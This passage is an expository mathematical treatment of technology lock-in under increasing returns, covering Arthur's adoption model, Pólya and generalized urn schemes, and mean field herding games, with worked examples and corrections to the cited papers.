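An outcome is efficient in his sense if, for both types, the payoff from the product people chose is always at least as high as the other product's would have been with the same number of buyers. Increasing returns can make an outcome inefficient even when everyone has the same taste. Suppose the payoff from A is 5 plus 1 for each earlier buyer of A, and the payoff from B is 3 plus 2 for each earlier buyer of B. The first buyer picks A, and so does everyone after her. The hundredth buyer gets 104, but she would have got 201 if everyone had bought B.

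An outcome is flexible if a small change in one product's payoff, made at any stage, can still affect how many people choose it later. After lock-in, the leader's advantage grows with every sale, so a small subsidy to the other product changes nobody's choice.

Even large changes in tastes can fail to break lock-in. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated the model with taste gaps of 0.6 and r = s = 0.01. Once A held two thirds of a market of more than 2,000 buyers, they multiplied everyone's liking for B by ten and divided everyone's liking for A by ten. None of the lock-ins broke. With r = s = 0.01, a lead of 1,500 users is worth 15 to each newcomer, while the new taste gaps were no larger than 8. Lock-in broke only when they changed the tastes by another factor of ten.

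The adoption process is predictable if a forecast made in advance comes ever closer to A's true share with probability one. Under constant or diminishing returns, a forecast of one half meets this condition. Under increasing returns, the share will go to either zero or one, and no advance forecast can be right for both outcomes, even though the observer in the example knows that the odds are two to one in favour of A.

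A process is ergodic if different orders of arrival almost always lead to the same long-run shares. Under increasing returns, the shares can depend on the order of arrival, which economists call path dependence.

### What path dependence means

In the example with barriers at −6 and +3, order of arrival alone determines what ten A-lovers and ten B-lovers buy. If three A-lovers happen to arrive first, all twenty people buy A. If six B-lovers arrive first, all twenty buy B. If the two types alternate, ten people buy each product.

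In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, an introduction to Arthur's 1989 article, Page distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. Every run of Arthur's model starts with no users on either side, so the differences between runs arise during adoption.

Every arrival between the barriers moves A's chance of winning by exactly 1/9, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. Early arrivals matter more on average because they are sure to find the market still open. By the fiftieth adoption, the market has locked in about 95 per cent of the time, and arrivals after lock-in make no difference.

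Path dependence is a property of the process, so it holds even when the better product wins. An observer who sees only that everyone uses A cannot tell whether A was bound to win or won by chance, which makes it hard to explain actual cases such as the QWERTY keyboard.

### How weak the pull can be

When everyone chooses at once, herding requires J to be at least b, so a weak pull rules it out. When people adopt one at a time, there is no such threshold. A lead of d is worth r × d to an A-lover and s × d to a B-lover, and d has no upper limit. However small r and s are, a large enough lead outweighs any given taste gap. A weaker pull puts the barriers further away, but the random walk still reaches one eventually.

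The wait grows with the square of that distance. The table assumes a taste gap of 5 for both types.

| r = s | Lead that locks in the market | Average adoptions before lock-in, equal types | A's chance of winning if 60% of arrivals prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 77% |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 2,601 | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 501 | 251,001 | over 99.99% |

The last column shows a further effect of the strength of the pull. When it is very strong, the first buyer decides the outcome, and a product that most people dislike has a good chance. When it is weak, the market stays open long enough for the majority's taste to show, and the more popular product almost always wins. Lock-in is certain in every row, but the winner is largely a matter of luck only in the upper ones. (If the two types are equally common, each product's chance is one half throughout.)

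Real markets are finite, so the probability of lock-in is somewhat below one, as Arthur notes. In a town of 100 people with barriers at −6 and +3, the chance that everyone buys before the market locks in is about 0.2 per cent. With barriers at −6 and +6, it is about 4 per cent.

Lock-in can be unlikely when the pull of earlier adopters is weak and the population is limited. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar simulated 10,000 people each buying one of two products. At r = s = 0.01, the market locks in at a lead of 61, after 3,721 adoptions on average, and has about a 5 per cent chance of still being open at the end. They reported that lock-in was the rule at this setting but often failed to occur when they halved r and s to 0.005. The theory implies this result, because the necessary lead rises to 121 and the average wait to 14,641 adoptions, which is more than the whole population. The market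 is then still open at the end about 55 per cent of the time.

For lock-in to be certain whatever the mix of types, both types must also care about other users. If A-lovers do but B-lovers don't (s = 0), B-lovers choose B however far ahead A is, so the market can lock in only to B. When the types are equally common, this happens with probability one, because a fair random walk eventually reaches every level, but the average wait is infinite. When 60 per cent of arrivals are A-lovers, B has only about a 9 per cent chance of ever getting the six-user lead it needs. Otherwise both products sell forever, and A's share settles at 60 per cent.

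### More than two kinds of taste

Roedenbeck and Nothnagel object that real buyers rarely fall into two camps. They argue that most people lean only slightly towards one of two close substitutes, so their model replaces Arthur's two types with tastes that follow a bell curve. They also criticise the two-camp model because other users have no effect on anyone's choice until they affect everyone's at once.

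Arthur had himself considered a range of tastes and expected it to change little. A gradual shift replaces the hard barriers, and more people go along with the leading product as its lead grows.

Lock-in comes sooner when some adopters have mild tastes. Suppose taste gaps are spread evenly from 5 in favour of B to 5 in favour of A, with r = s = 1. When A is one ahead, 60 per cent of arrivals buy it, and when it is three ahead, 80 per cent do. The market locks in after about 9 adoptions on average, compared with 36 when everyone has a gap of 5.

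If there is no limit to how strongly someone can prefer a product, as when tastes follow a bell curve, no lead is large enough to convert everyone who might arrive. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel therefore suggest saying that lock-in has occurred when the probability that the market returns to an even split falls below some chosen level.

Even so, if the average taste gap is finite, then with probability one all buyers after some point choose the same product. Once a product is well ahead, its lead grows by almost one on average with each arrival, and the chance that the next buyer's taste outweighs the lead falls so fast that these chances add up to a finite number. Only finitely many people therefore ever buy the losing product, though nobody can know at the time who the last of them is. In the logistic town, where everyone chose at once, some people always held out, because the pull of other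 users could never exceed J.

### Expectations about later buyers

Buyers in Arthur's model have no reason to guess what later buyers will do, since later sales don't affect them. This assumption fits a machine whose design improves with experience, but it fits a communication standard badly because a standard's users also gain from everyone who joins after them.

Arthur did not model this case in 1983, but he thought increasing returns would probably still drive out one of the products, because beliefs about which will prevail can be self-fulfilling even when they have little basis. The 1989 article states that rational expectations about later choices can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

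In the example, A's chance of winning is already 7/9 when it is only one ahead. A B-lover who also cares about future users should expect most of them to end up on A, so she may switch when A leads by one or two instead of waiting for a lead of three. Switching earlier moves the barrier closer, which makes A more likely to win from any given lead and gives the next B-lover even more reason to switch.

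### When a lead stops counting

The certainty of lock-in depends on a lead of a given size keeping its value as the market grows. If other users can never add more than 1 to a product's payoff, an adopter whose own taste favors B by 2 will never choose A. Arthur accepted that both products can survive when the gains from adoption are limited in this way.

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar instead assumed that buyers cannot tell which product is ahead when the lead is less than 5 per cent of the market, and that they then follow their own taste. Lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. After 10,000 sales, 5 per cent is 500 users, about eight times the lead otherwise needed for lock-in, while a random walk of that length typically produces a lead of about 100. The lead a product needs now grows in proportion to the market, and the typical lead from a random walk grows more slowly.

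## When payoffs depend on market share

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar made the barrier grow with the market by assuming that buyers overlook small leads. The barrier also grows with the market if people notice every lead but care about an app's share of users. For example, someone who writes to twenty people benefits according to how many of them use her app. If the twenty are a fair sample of the town, that number depends on the app's share and not on the town's size. Her payoff is then θa + Jam, as in the one-shot game, and other people's choices can never add more than J to it.

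Suppose newcomers arrive one at a time and choose permanently, as in Arthur's model, and m is now A's lead divided by n, the number of people who have already chosen. A B-lover with taste −b is willing to choose A once m reaches b/J, which means A must lead by (b/J) × n users. When J = 2b, the required lead is 50 users if 100 people have chosen and 5,000 if 10,000 have. Arthur's linear model amounts to letting J grow in proportion to n.

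### Can a lead catch a moving barrier?

As long as both types follow private taste and are equally common, the lead behaves like the running score of a series of coin tosses, and its typical size after n adoptions is the square root of n. A barrier proportional to n grows faster than that. Arthur gives the exact condition in a footnote. When the barriers move, lock-in is certain only if they stay within "iterated-logarithm-law limits" from some point onward.

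The limit he refers to is √(2n ln ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the coin is tossed forever, the score comes close to this curve infinitely often, but it exceeds the curve by any fixed percentage only a finite number of times.

| Adoptions so far | Typical lead | Iterated-logarithm limit | Lead A needs when J = 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 17 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 211 | 5,000 |
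| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,292 | 500,000 |

The limit is only slightly larger than the typical lead, so barriers that the walk must eventually hit can be only slightly lower than barriers it may miss. The walk must eventually hit a barrier at three times the square root of n, but the limit does not overtake that barrier until about 10^39 adoptions. A barrier proportional to n is far above the limit, so the walk may never hit it.

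The walk can still hit a barrier of this kind while the market is small and the required lead is only two or three users. So lock-in may happen, and its probability depends on the tastes of the people who arrive.

### The urn function

Probability theorists model such a market as an urn. White balls stand for users of A and black balls for users of B. Each new adopter adds one ball, which is white with probability f(x), where x is the current share of white balls and f is called the urn function. *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1994) collects and extends the main theorems about these urns, several of which date from the early 1980s.

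When payoffs depend on market share, f is the one-shot game's map from expected to actual balance, expressed in shares. The game's equilibria are the points where f(x) = x, and the same slope test separates the stable ones from the unstable. The urn theorems also give the probability of reaching each one.

After n people have adopted, the next adopter changes A's share x by (f(x) − x)/(n + 1) on average, so the share tends to rise where f(x) is above x and fall where it is below. The steps shrink as the market grows, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no upper limit, so a persistent tendency in one direction can move the share any distance. The random part of the steps mostly cancels out, so with probability one the share approaches the set of points where f(x) = x. If f jumps from below x to above x without equalling it, the location of the jump also counts as such a point.

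Where f crosses from above x to below it, the point is stable and the share settles there with positive probability. A crossing from below to above is unstable. If f is continuous nearby, the share settles at such a point with probability zero, because random variation keeps moving it off the point and it then tends to move further away. Dosi and colleagues extended this result to cases where f jumps to 0 or 1 on one side of the point, which happens when a whole camp switches at once.

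The end points 0 and 1 need a separate condition. The probability that every newcomer from the start chooses B is the product of the values of 1 − f(x) along the way. This product is positive if the values of f(x) are all below 1 and have a finite sum, and A's share then has a positive chance of going to zero. Swapping A and B gives the condition for A to take the whole market.

Logistic tastes fail this test. When βJ = 2, 1.8 per cent of newcomers choose A even if everybody before them chose B, so the sum is infinite. Because the even split is unstable, the share goes to 98 or 2 per cent with probability one. About one newcomer in 47 then keeps choosing the minority product indefinitely, whereas under payoffs that count users, everyone after some point chose the same product even when tastes had no upper limit.

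### Evenly spread tastes

When tastes are uniform between −b and b, the urn function is a straight line through the even split with slope J/b, cut off at 0 and 1. The long-run market share depends on whether that slope is above or below one.

When J > b, the even split is unstable, and the only other points with f(x) = x are 0 and 1. One product's share therefore tends to 1 with probability one. Once A's share reaches (1 + b/J)/2, even the most reluctant newcomer chooses A, and the same holds for B, so only finitely many people ever buy the losing product. Herding therefore occurs with probability one, even though the pull of other users never exceeds J.

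If J = 2b and a market starts with one user of each product, it locks in after two adoptions with probability 5/6. The first newcomer gives one product, say A, two thirds of the market. The next newcomer picks A unless her taste for B is stronger than two thirds of b, which happens with probability 1/6. If she picks A, its share rises to 75 per cent, and every later newcomer picks it too.

When J is only just above b, lock-in is equally certain but may take longer than any real market lasts. The average balance grows like n raised to the power J/b − 1, so it doubles whenever the market doubles if J = 2b, but only when the market grows about a thousandfold if J = 1.1b. At J = 1.1b, lock-in also requires a share of more than 95 per cent.

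**When J is below b**, the even split is the only point where f(x) = x, so the market ends up equally divided with probability one. An early lead fades, but again slowly if J is close to b. If J = 0.9b and A has 80 of the first 100 users, A still has about 65 per cent on average when the market reaches 100,000 users.

When J equals b, f(x) = x everywhere, so each newcomer chooses A with probability equal to A's current share. This is the urn that George Pólya studied in 1930, in which one draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour. On average the share neither rises nor falls, and it drifts until the steps become too small to move it much.

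A's market share does settle, but at a random value. Starting from one user each, two newcomers both choose A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, both choose B with probability 1/3, and split with probability 1/3. After any number of adoptions, every possible count of A-users is equally likely. In the limit, any share between 0 and 100 per cent is as likely as any other. Castaldi and Dosi, in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, use this urn as an example of a process with many equally good end states, although they wrongly state in the appendix that one colour ends up dominant. The chance that the first t newcomers all choose B is 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero as t grows, so the probability that every newcomer chooses the same product is zero.

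Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, use Pólya's urn to weigh a head start against the strength of feedback. After each draw, they add S balls matching the one drawn, as if S people copied the person who looked around. Each product's limiting share then follows a Beta distribution whose parameters are the two products' starting users divided by S, so only the ratio of starting users to S matters. For example, the distribution is the same when each product starts with five users and S = 5 as when each starts with one user and S = 1.

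Suppose A starts with six users and B with four. With S = 1, A has a 75 per cent chance of ending up ahead and a 17 per cent chance of ending up with more than three quarters of the market. With S = 2, those chances are 69 and 26 per cent. The stronger feedback makes A more likely to lose its lead, because a few early draws can overturn it, but also more likely to dominate the market.

### Two camps

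In the town with tastes +b and −b, the even split is stable for every J above b, as in the one-shot game. The share can also go to 0 or 1, and the number of people who had chosen before the newcomers arrived determines how likely each of the three outcomes is.

When J = 2b, as before, A locks in once its share reaches 75 per cent, or three A-users for every B-user, assuming for now that an indifferent newcomer joins the larger group. We can track this with a score equal to the number of A-users minus three times the number of B-users. Each A-lover who arrives raises the score by 1, each B-lover lowers it by 3, and A locks in when the score reaches zero. With one user of each product at the start, the score is 1 − 3 = −2, so it has to rise by two points.

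Let q be the probability that the score ever gets one point above where it stands now. Half the time the next arrival is an A-lover, and the climb is over. Half the time she is a B-lover, and the score then has four points to climb, one after another. So

q = ½ + ½q⁴

The score falls by one point per arrival on average, which rules out the solution q = 1. The other solution between 0 and 1 is q ≈ 0.544. The chance of climbing two points is q², or 29.6 per cent, and B's chance is the same. These add up to 59.1 per cent, but the sum counts twice any sequence of arrivals that would take the score to A's barrier and later to B's. Subtracting about 0.4 points for these sequences gives a lock-in probability of about 59 per cent.

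This is easy to check. Half of all markets lock in straight away because the first two newcomers have the same taste. The other half reach two users for each product, and from there the chance of lock-in is 17.5 per cent. The overall chance of lock-in is therefore half of 100 per cent plus half of 17.5 per cent, or about 58.7 per cent.

| Users of each product at the start | Probability of lock-in (J = 2b) |
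|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.001% |

If the score never reaches a barrier, everyone keeps following private taste, and the shares converge on one half. Each additional pair of early users, one for each product, cuts the chance of a herd by about 70 per cent. Once each product has fifty users, the chance of ever leaving the split is about one in 10^26, so the split is in practice as permanent as a herd. Under Arthur's linear payoffs, equal starting numbers made no difference, because only the lead mattered.

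A product's chance of locking in the market also depends on the number of users, even when its share is the same. If A starts with two users and B with one, A locks in the market with probability 54 per cent. If A starts with ten and B with five, the probability is 5 per cent.

As in Arthur's model, the rule for ties matters while the market is small. If indifferent newcomers follow their own taste instead, A needs more than 75 per cent of the market, and a market that starts with one user of each product locks in only 32 per cent of the time.

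At J = 5b, A needs only 60 per cent of users to win over the B-lovers. Lock-in then has a probability of about 36 per cent if each product starts with ten users, and is certain if each starts with one, because the first newcomer gives one product two thirds of the market. The theorem on stable points therefore has a small gap. Dosi and colleagues state it for every starting share close enough to the point, even with one ball of each colour, but it holds only if the starting base is large enough that the first few arrivals can't push the share out of range. The base required grows with J, but for every J some base gives the split a positive probability.

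The split disappears only if the camps are unequal enough. If 80 per cent of a town's arrivals are A-lovers, the split stops being an equilibrium once J exceeds 1.67b, so J = 2b is high enough to rule it out. If people followed their private tastes, A's share would reach 80 per cent, but B-lovers start choosing A once its share passes 75 per cent. Herding is then certain, and if each product starts with one user, A wins about 96 per cent of the time.

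### Newcomers who ask a few users

Dosi and colleagues applied the theorems to newcomers who cannot see the whole market. Two products are equally good, and each newcomer asks an odd number of existing users which one they have. With a fixed probability she chooses the product most of them have, and otherwise she chooses the other. This could represent products with network effects that she can estimate only from a sample.

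If each new adopter asks one person and always copies him, the market is a Pólya urn. If she sometimes does the opposite, however rarely, the urn function becomes flatter than the diagonal f(x) = x, and the market converges to an even split with probability one.

Asking three people makes the urn function S-shaped, since a sample exaggerates whichever product is ahead. If A has 70 per cent of users, a majority of a sample of three uses A 78 per cent of the time. Newcomers who always follow the majority produce a monopoly with probability one. If 10 per cent of them go against it, the market ends up at 85–15 in favour of one product or the other, and if more than one in six do, only the even split is left. When newcomers ask five people, it takes 23 per cent. (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1991), in the working-paper version of *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, put this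 cutoff at one half for every sample size above one. The journal article has the correct formula.)

Even a small rate of contrary choices rules out complete herding, but a market can stay lopsided when that rate is fairly large. Dosi and colleagues see this as a reason why imperfect information can keep two technologies in use.

They also let the sellers set prices. Each firm cuts its price until it reaches a target market share, then raises it to profit from its position. If A leads and its price rises steeply enough, a newcomer's chance of choosing A drops below A's share before that share reaches 100 per cent. The urn function then crosses the diagonal from above, and the market can settle at the crossing with both products on sale.

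### Unbounded returns and monopoly

Bassanini and Dosi argue in *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence* (1998) that unbounded returns to adoption are neither necessary nor sufficient for a monopoly. Economists often use such returns to explain monopolies in markets with network effects, which Bassanini and Dosi attribute to a misreading of Arthur.

The uniform town already shows that they aren't necessary. A footnote in Arthur gives a more surprising example, in which payoffs level off but lock-in still happens at a fixed lead. Suppose both products approach the same quality ceiling, and each new user halves a product's remaining shortfall. For a B-lover, the shortfall starts at 1 for B and 4 for A. She prefers A once it is three users ahead, whether the totals are 3 and 0 or 1,003 and 1,000. If the A-lovers' shortfalls start at 1 for A and 32 for B,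 they prefer B once it is six ahead. These are the same barriers as in the earlier example, so lock-in is certain and takes 18 adoptions on average.

This example is weak because by the thousandth user the two products differ too little for anyone to notice, and even a slight reluctance to go against habit would outweigh the difference. It also assumes that returns to both products level off at the same height. If they level off at different heights, as Arthur also says, the market gradually comes to resemble one with constant returns, and both products can survive.

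Logarithmic returns show why unbounded returns aren't sufficient. Let a product with N users add c × ln(N) to the payoff. This grows without limit, but the advantage of A over B is

2θ + c × ln(users of A / users of B)

Only the ratio of the two products' user numbers matters, and therefore only their market shares. A lead of 1,000 users is worth c × 0.69 when the totals are 2,000 and 1,000, but c × 0.001 when they are 1,001,000 and 1,000,000. In the two-camp town, a B-lover joins A when the ratio reaches e^(2b/c). If c is about 1.82b, that ratio is three to one, as in the case J = 2b, and all the probabilities in the table above apply. With five users each at the start, a market with unlimited increasing returns ends up evenly split 99.5 per cent of the time.

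With evenly spread tastes, the same logarithmic returns make lock-in certain if c is larger than b. If c is smaller than b, the market can split evenly or settle on either product, since everyone still chooses the leading product once the ratio of users is extreme enough.

Bassanini and Dosi (1999), in *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, conclude that the long-run pattern depends on how strong the increasing returns are relative to the differences among adopters. The urn functions support this if "differences" includes the shape of the distribution as well as its width. In the uniform town, doubling J can turn a market that was sure to split into one that is sure to herd. In the two-camp town, a market with enough early users can still end up split no matter how much J rises.

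### How fast each outcome arrives

The theorems describe where a market ends up if it goes on forever. Bassanini and Dosi argue that markets with network effects rarely show a stable division without one overwhelming leader, and that the speed of convergence explains this. A market can approach monopoly faster than it can approach any division in which both products survive. Convergence to a division is generally so slow, they say, that the environment changes before the shares settle.

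In the urn model, market shares settle faster after lock-in than in a shared market. After lock-in to A, the number of B users stays fixed while the market grows, so B's share falls in proportion to 1/n, and a thousandfold growth in the market cuts it to a thousandth. In a shared market, newcomers keep choosing both products at random, and the typical distance from the final division shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n. The same growth cuts that distance to about a thirtieth at best.

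How much this explains depends on J. In the two-camp town with J = 2b, a market that stays split evens out fairly quickly and is typically within half a percentage point of 50–50 after 10,000 adoptions. In the uniform town with J = 0.9b, the market must grow a thousandfold to halve an early lead, and a new generation of products could easily arrive before then. An observer would then see a market with a clear leader that never settles, and could mistake it for one heading for monopoly.

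Economists also disagree about what needs explaining. Kattuman and Lewis count a dominant firm with several smaller rivals as a stable division of the market, and consider this arguably more common than strict monopoly, even with network effects. An urn with a stable point at 85 or 98 per cent would produce such a market, as would Pólya's urn after an uneven start.

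## Players who choose repeatedly and look ahead

Buyers in the urn models choose once and consider only earlier buyers' choices. A messaging app user, however, can switch next month, so her choice today may depend on which app she expects other people to be using by then. Economists and mathematicians study such problems as mean field games, in which people make choices over time in a population too large for any one of them to affect. Lasry and Lions introduced the theory in the mid-2000s, and Huang, Caines and Malhamé did so independently in the same period.

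In a mean field game, each player forecasts the path that the population's choices will follow over time and works out her best plan given that forecast. The game is in equilibrium when everyone carries out such a plan and the population follows the path they forecast. The one-shot game's map from expected to actual balance works in the same way, except that the forecast is a single number instead of a whole path.

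### Vasal's game

In every round of Vasal's game, infinitely many players each use A or B. A player's current taste x is +1 if she prefers A and −1 if she prefers B, and she gets

payoff this round = αxa + (1 − α)am

A player can switch products without penalty. She values a payoff next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is the discount factor. Vasal sets δ at 0.9, so a payoff ten rounds away is worth about 35 per cent as much as the same payoff now.

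After each round, a player's taste flips with probability p1 if she used the product she prefers and p2 if she used the other one. Vasal assumes that p1 is smaller than p2, so players tend to develop a preference for whichever product they use. In his examples, p1 = 0.1 and p2 = 0.3. Players can't see each other's tastes, but they all know z, the share of the population that currently prefers A.

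Vasal looks for a rule that assigns an action to each type of player at every possible value of z. A candidate rule and z together fix the adoption balance this round and the value of z next round. For each type, the value of an action is this round's payoff plus δ times the expected value of entering the next round with whatever taste results. The rule is an equilibrium if neither type can do better at any z by choosing the other action. Finding such a rule is hard because it determines what the crowd does and must also be the best reply to that crowd. The value of starting this round must also follow from the value of starting the next one.

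Vasal solved these equations numerically. He found that everyone uses B, whatever their taste, when α is 0.16 or less. When α is between 0.16 and 0.58, herding may occur, depending on the initial state of the population. It does not occur when α is above 0.58. He presents the two thresholds as numerical observations and does not prove them.

### Checking the herd at α = 0.1

The case α = 0.1 is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose everyone uses B in every round. The balance is then −1 forever, whatever happens to tastes. A B-lover gets 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 this round and an A-lover gets −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. If V(B) and V(A) are the total discounted payoffs of the two types, then

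V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(B) + 0.1 V(A)]

V(A) = 0.8 + 0.9 × [0.3 V(B) + 0.7 V(A)]

The solution is V(B) = 9.61 and V(A) = 9.17. Comparing these values with the payoff from using A for one round and then returning to B shows whether anyone wants to leave the herd.

| | Uses B throughout | Uses A this round, then B |
|---|---|---|
| B-lover | 9.61 | 7.53 |
| A-lover | 9.17 | 7.50 |

Both types lose by leaving. If leaving for one round never pays, no longer absence pays either, so herding on B is an equilibrium.

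Vasal reports slightly lower values, 9.53 and 9.1. Substituting them into the right-hand sides of the equations gives 9.54 and 9.11, so they are only approximately a solution. Iterating from zero and stopping after about 45 rounds would fall short by roughly this much. The difference does not affect the conclusion.

### Why patience makes herding easier

In the one-shot game, herding is an equilibrium only if α is at most 1/2. Players who look ahead can sustain it at higher values of α, because one benefit of using a product they dislike is that it helps them come to like it.

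Take an A-lover in a population that uses B. By using B this round instead of A, she gives up 2α in taste and gains 2(1 − α) from being with the crowd. Her taste is also more likely to have changed to B by next round, by p2 − p1. A player who likes the product everyone uses is better off by 2α this round, and part of that advantage lasts. Each round the difference in expected taste between a B-lover and an A-lover shrinks to 1 − p1 − p2 of its former size, so the advantage is worth 2α/(1 − δ(1 − p1 − p2)) in total. The A-lover's expected future gain from using B is therefore 2ακ, where

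κ = δ(p2 − p1)/(1 − δ(1 − p1 − p2))

So κ is the fraction of her sacrifice that she can expect to get back later. She stays with the crowd if 2α is at most 2(1 − α) + 2ακ, which simplifies to

α ≤ 1/(2 − κ)

With Vasal's numbers, κ is 0.18/0.46, or 0.39, and herding can sustain itself up to α = 0.62. In terms of J and b, the condition J ≥ b becomes J ≥ (1 − κ)b, so the influence of other users needs to be only 61 per cent as strong as private taste.

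| δ | p1 | p2 | κ | Largest α at which herding sustains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Patience matters only because choices affect tastes. If tastes flip at the same rate whatever people use, as in the fifth row, a patient player behaves exactly like one who cares only about the present. If people instead tired of what they used, so that p1 was 0.3 and p2 was 0.1, the limit would fall to 0.42. Vasal rules out that case by assuming that p1 is below p2.

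The formula also shows that herding is still possible beyond Vasal's upper threshold. At α = 0.6, where he reports no herding, everyone using B still satisfies his equations.

### Other equilibria with the same numbers

The game treats the products alike, so herding on A is also an equilibrium. The calculation must therefore have ended on B because of how Vasal set it up.

The split outcome is also an equilibrium at α = 0.1. Suppose half the population prefers A, as in Vasal's example, and everyone uses the product she prefers. As in the half-and-half town, the balance is zero, and each player gets 0.1 a round from the product she likes and −0.1 from the other. Equal numbers change taste in each direction, so the population stays evenly divided. Because the two products are equally popular, a player gains nothing by coming to prefer one over the other, so nobody has a reason to use the product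 she likes less.

Each player's total payoff is 1 in the split and more than 9 in either herd. Everyone would gain if the whole population moved to one app, but no single player can make that happen.

The split doesn't depend on a perfectly even start. If A has a small lead in tastes and everyone follows taste, the lead shrinks to 1 − 2p1 = 0.8 of its size each round. A B-lover who uses A for a round gives up 2α, gains 2(1 − α)m, and is more likely to end up liking the leading product. Adding up these effects with Vasal's numbers, she stays with B as long as

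m ≤ α/(1 − α) ÷ 1.34

The 1.34 is 1 plus the future value of liking the leading product, so it would be 1 without foresight. Foresight makes the split more fragile here for the same reason that it makes a herd more robust.

| α | Shares preferring A at the start from which following taste is an equilibrium | Is everyone using B an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% to 54% | yes |
| 0.2 | 41% to 59% | yes |
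| 0.4 | 25% to 75% | yes |
| 0.5 | 13% to 87% | yes |
| 0.6 | any | yes |
| 0.7 | any | no |

Following taste is an equilibrium from every starting point once α reaches 0.573, close to the 0.58 above which Vasal found no herding. His upper threshold therefore seems to mark where this becomes true. The lower threshold of 0.16 has no similar explanation, because at every α above zero following taste is an equilibrium if the population starts close enough to evenly divided.

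Still more equilibria exist if players can coordinate on a date. From an even start at α = 0.1, everyone could follow private taste for 50 rounds and then switch to B together. An A-lover who moved to B one round early, to acquire the right taste in time, would lose 0.2 in that round and gain only about 0.08 later. The gain is smaller the further away the switch is. The same holds for any other date and for a switch to A. Vasal excludes these equilibria by allowing players to respond only to their own taste and to z, which stays at one half until the switch.

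### The case α = 0.2

Vasal also finds that the outcome depends on the starting state when α = 0.2. In his results, players herd on B when at most 33 per cent of them prefer A, herd on A when more than 66 per cent do, and follow their private tastes in between.

The broad pattern matches the table above, but some details do not. Suppose 65 per cent of players prefer A and everyone follows taste, so the balance is 0.3. A player who prefers B then gets −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.04 from A and −0.04 from B. She does better with A even before considering the future, so following taste cannot be an equilibrium in this case. It is an equilibrium when between 41 and 59 per cent of players prefer A, not between 33 and 66.

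The paper also gives the long-run share of players who prefer A as 0.33 in a herd on B and 0.66 in a herd on A. With flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, these should be 0.25 and 0.75. The share in a herd depends only on those two probabilities, and Vasal himself gives 0.25 for the herd at α = 0.1. He also appears to have swapped the cut-offs for the two types. Under the printed cut-offs, every player uses the product she likes less when the share is between 33 and 66 per cent.

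These errors don't affect the calculation for α = 0.1, which is the basis for the claim about probability one, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact thresholds.

### What "with probability 1" means here

Vasal concludes that "for α = 0.1 herding occurs with probability 1", but the calculation behind this contains no random events. Hajek and Livesay (2019), in *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, note that a population's behaviour becomes deterministic in the limit of infinitely many players. In the herd on B, the share of players who prefer A always falls from 50 per cent to 40, 34 and 30.4 per cent and on towards 25.

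Herding has probability one in this equilibrium only because everyone's strategy is to use B from the first round. In the split equilibrium, with the same α, starting state and tastes, herding has probability zero. Arthur's result, by contrast, holds for almost every random history of a game that does not have these multiple equilibria.

In the solved case, players herd immediately and only their tastes change gradually, although the abstract's phrase "eventually herd" could suggest that a population starts out divided and converges.

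Other games with complementarities also have multiple equilibria. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (2010) proves that, in a broad class of dynamic games, there is a largest and a smallest equilibrium among those in which players' actions rise with their own state. The herd on A corresponds to the largest and the herd on B to the smallest. *Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities* (Dianetti, Federico and colleagues, 2024) uses this ordering to search for equilibria among competing producers. It runs one calculation that converges to the largest equilibrium and another that converges to the smallest, and studies how the gap between them depends on the strength of the interaction. In Vasal's game, starting one calculation from "everyone uses A" and another from "everyone uses B" would have found both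 herds at every α up to 0.62.

Neither calculation would have found the split, which lies between their results. *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games* (2024), a study of algorithms for such games, includes a two-state example with equilibria at 75–25, 25–75 and 50–50.

### Which equilibrium does a large finite population reach?

Real populations are finite, so one way to choose among the equilibria is to solve the game for N players and see what happens as N grows. Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* for a game with two states and no private tastes. Each player is in state A or B and controls how quickly she switches, and her payoff falls with the square of that speed. At a final date T, she receives the balance m if she is in A and −m if she is in B.

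In the infinite population, the number of equilibria depends on how long the game lasts. For small T there is only one, since there is too little time to move cheaply. Once T exceeds a critical value, which is between 1/2 and 2 depending on the starting balance, there are three. Suppose 60 per cent of players start in A and T = 2. The final balance M must satisfy

4M³ − 3M = 0.2

The three solutions give final shares for A of about 95, 47 and 8 per cent. In the last case, A's share falls that far from an initial 60 per cent because everyone expects it to.

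With a finite number of players, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which each player responds to the date and to everyone's current state. It can be found by working backwards from the final date, since at each moment every player has a single best switching speed. Cecchin and colleagues proved that in this equilibrium a player who is already with the majority never switches, so the majority can only grow. As the number of players increases, the outcome approaches the equilibrium in which the initial majority keeps its lead, the one at 95 per cent in the example.

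The finite game excludes the other two because a strategy must be the best choice in every situation that could arise. In the infinite game, players take the forecast path as given, so a forecast that A will collapse gives A-users a reason to leave. In the finite game, A-users do best by staying as long as A has a majority, whatever the forecast.

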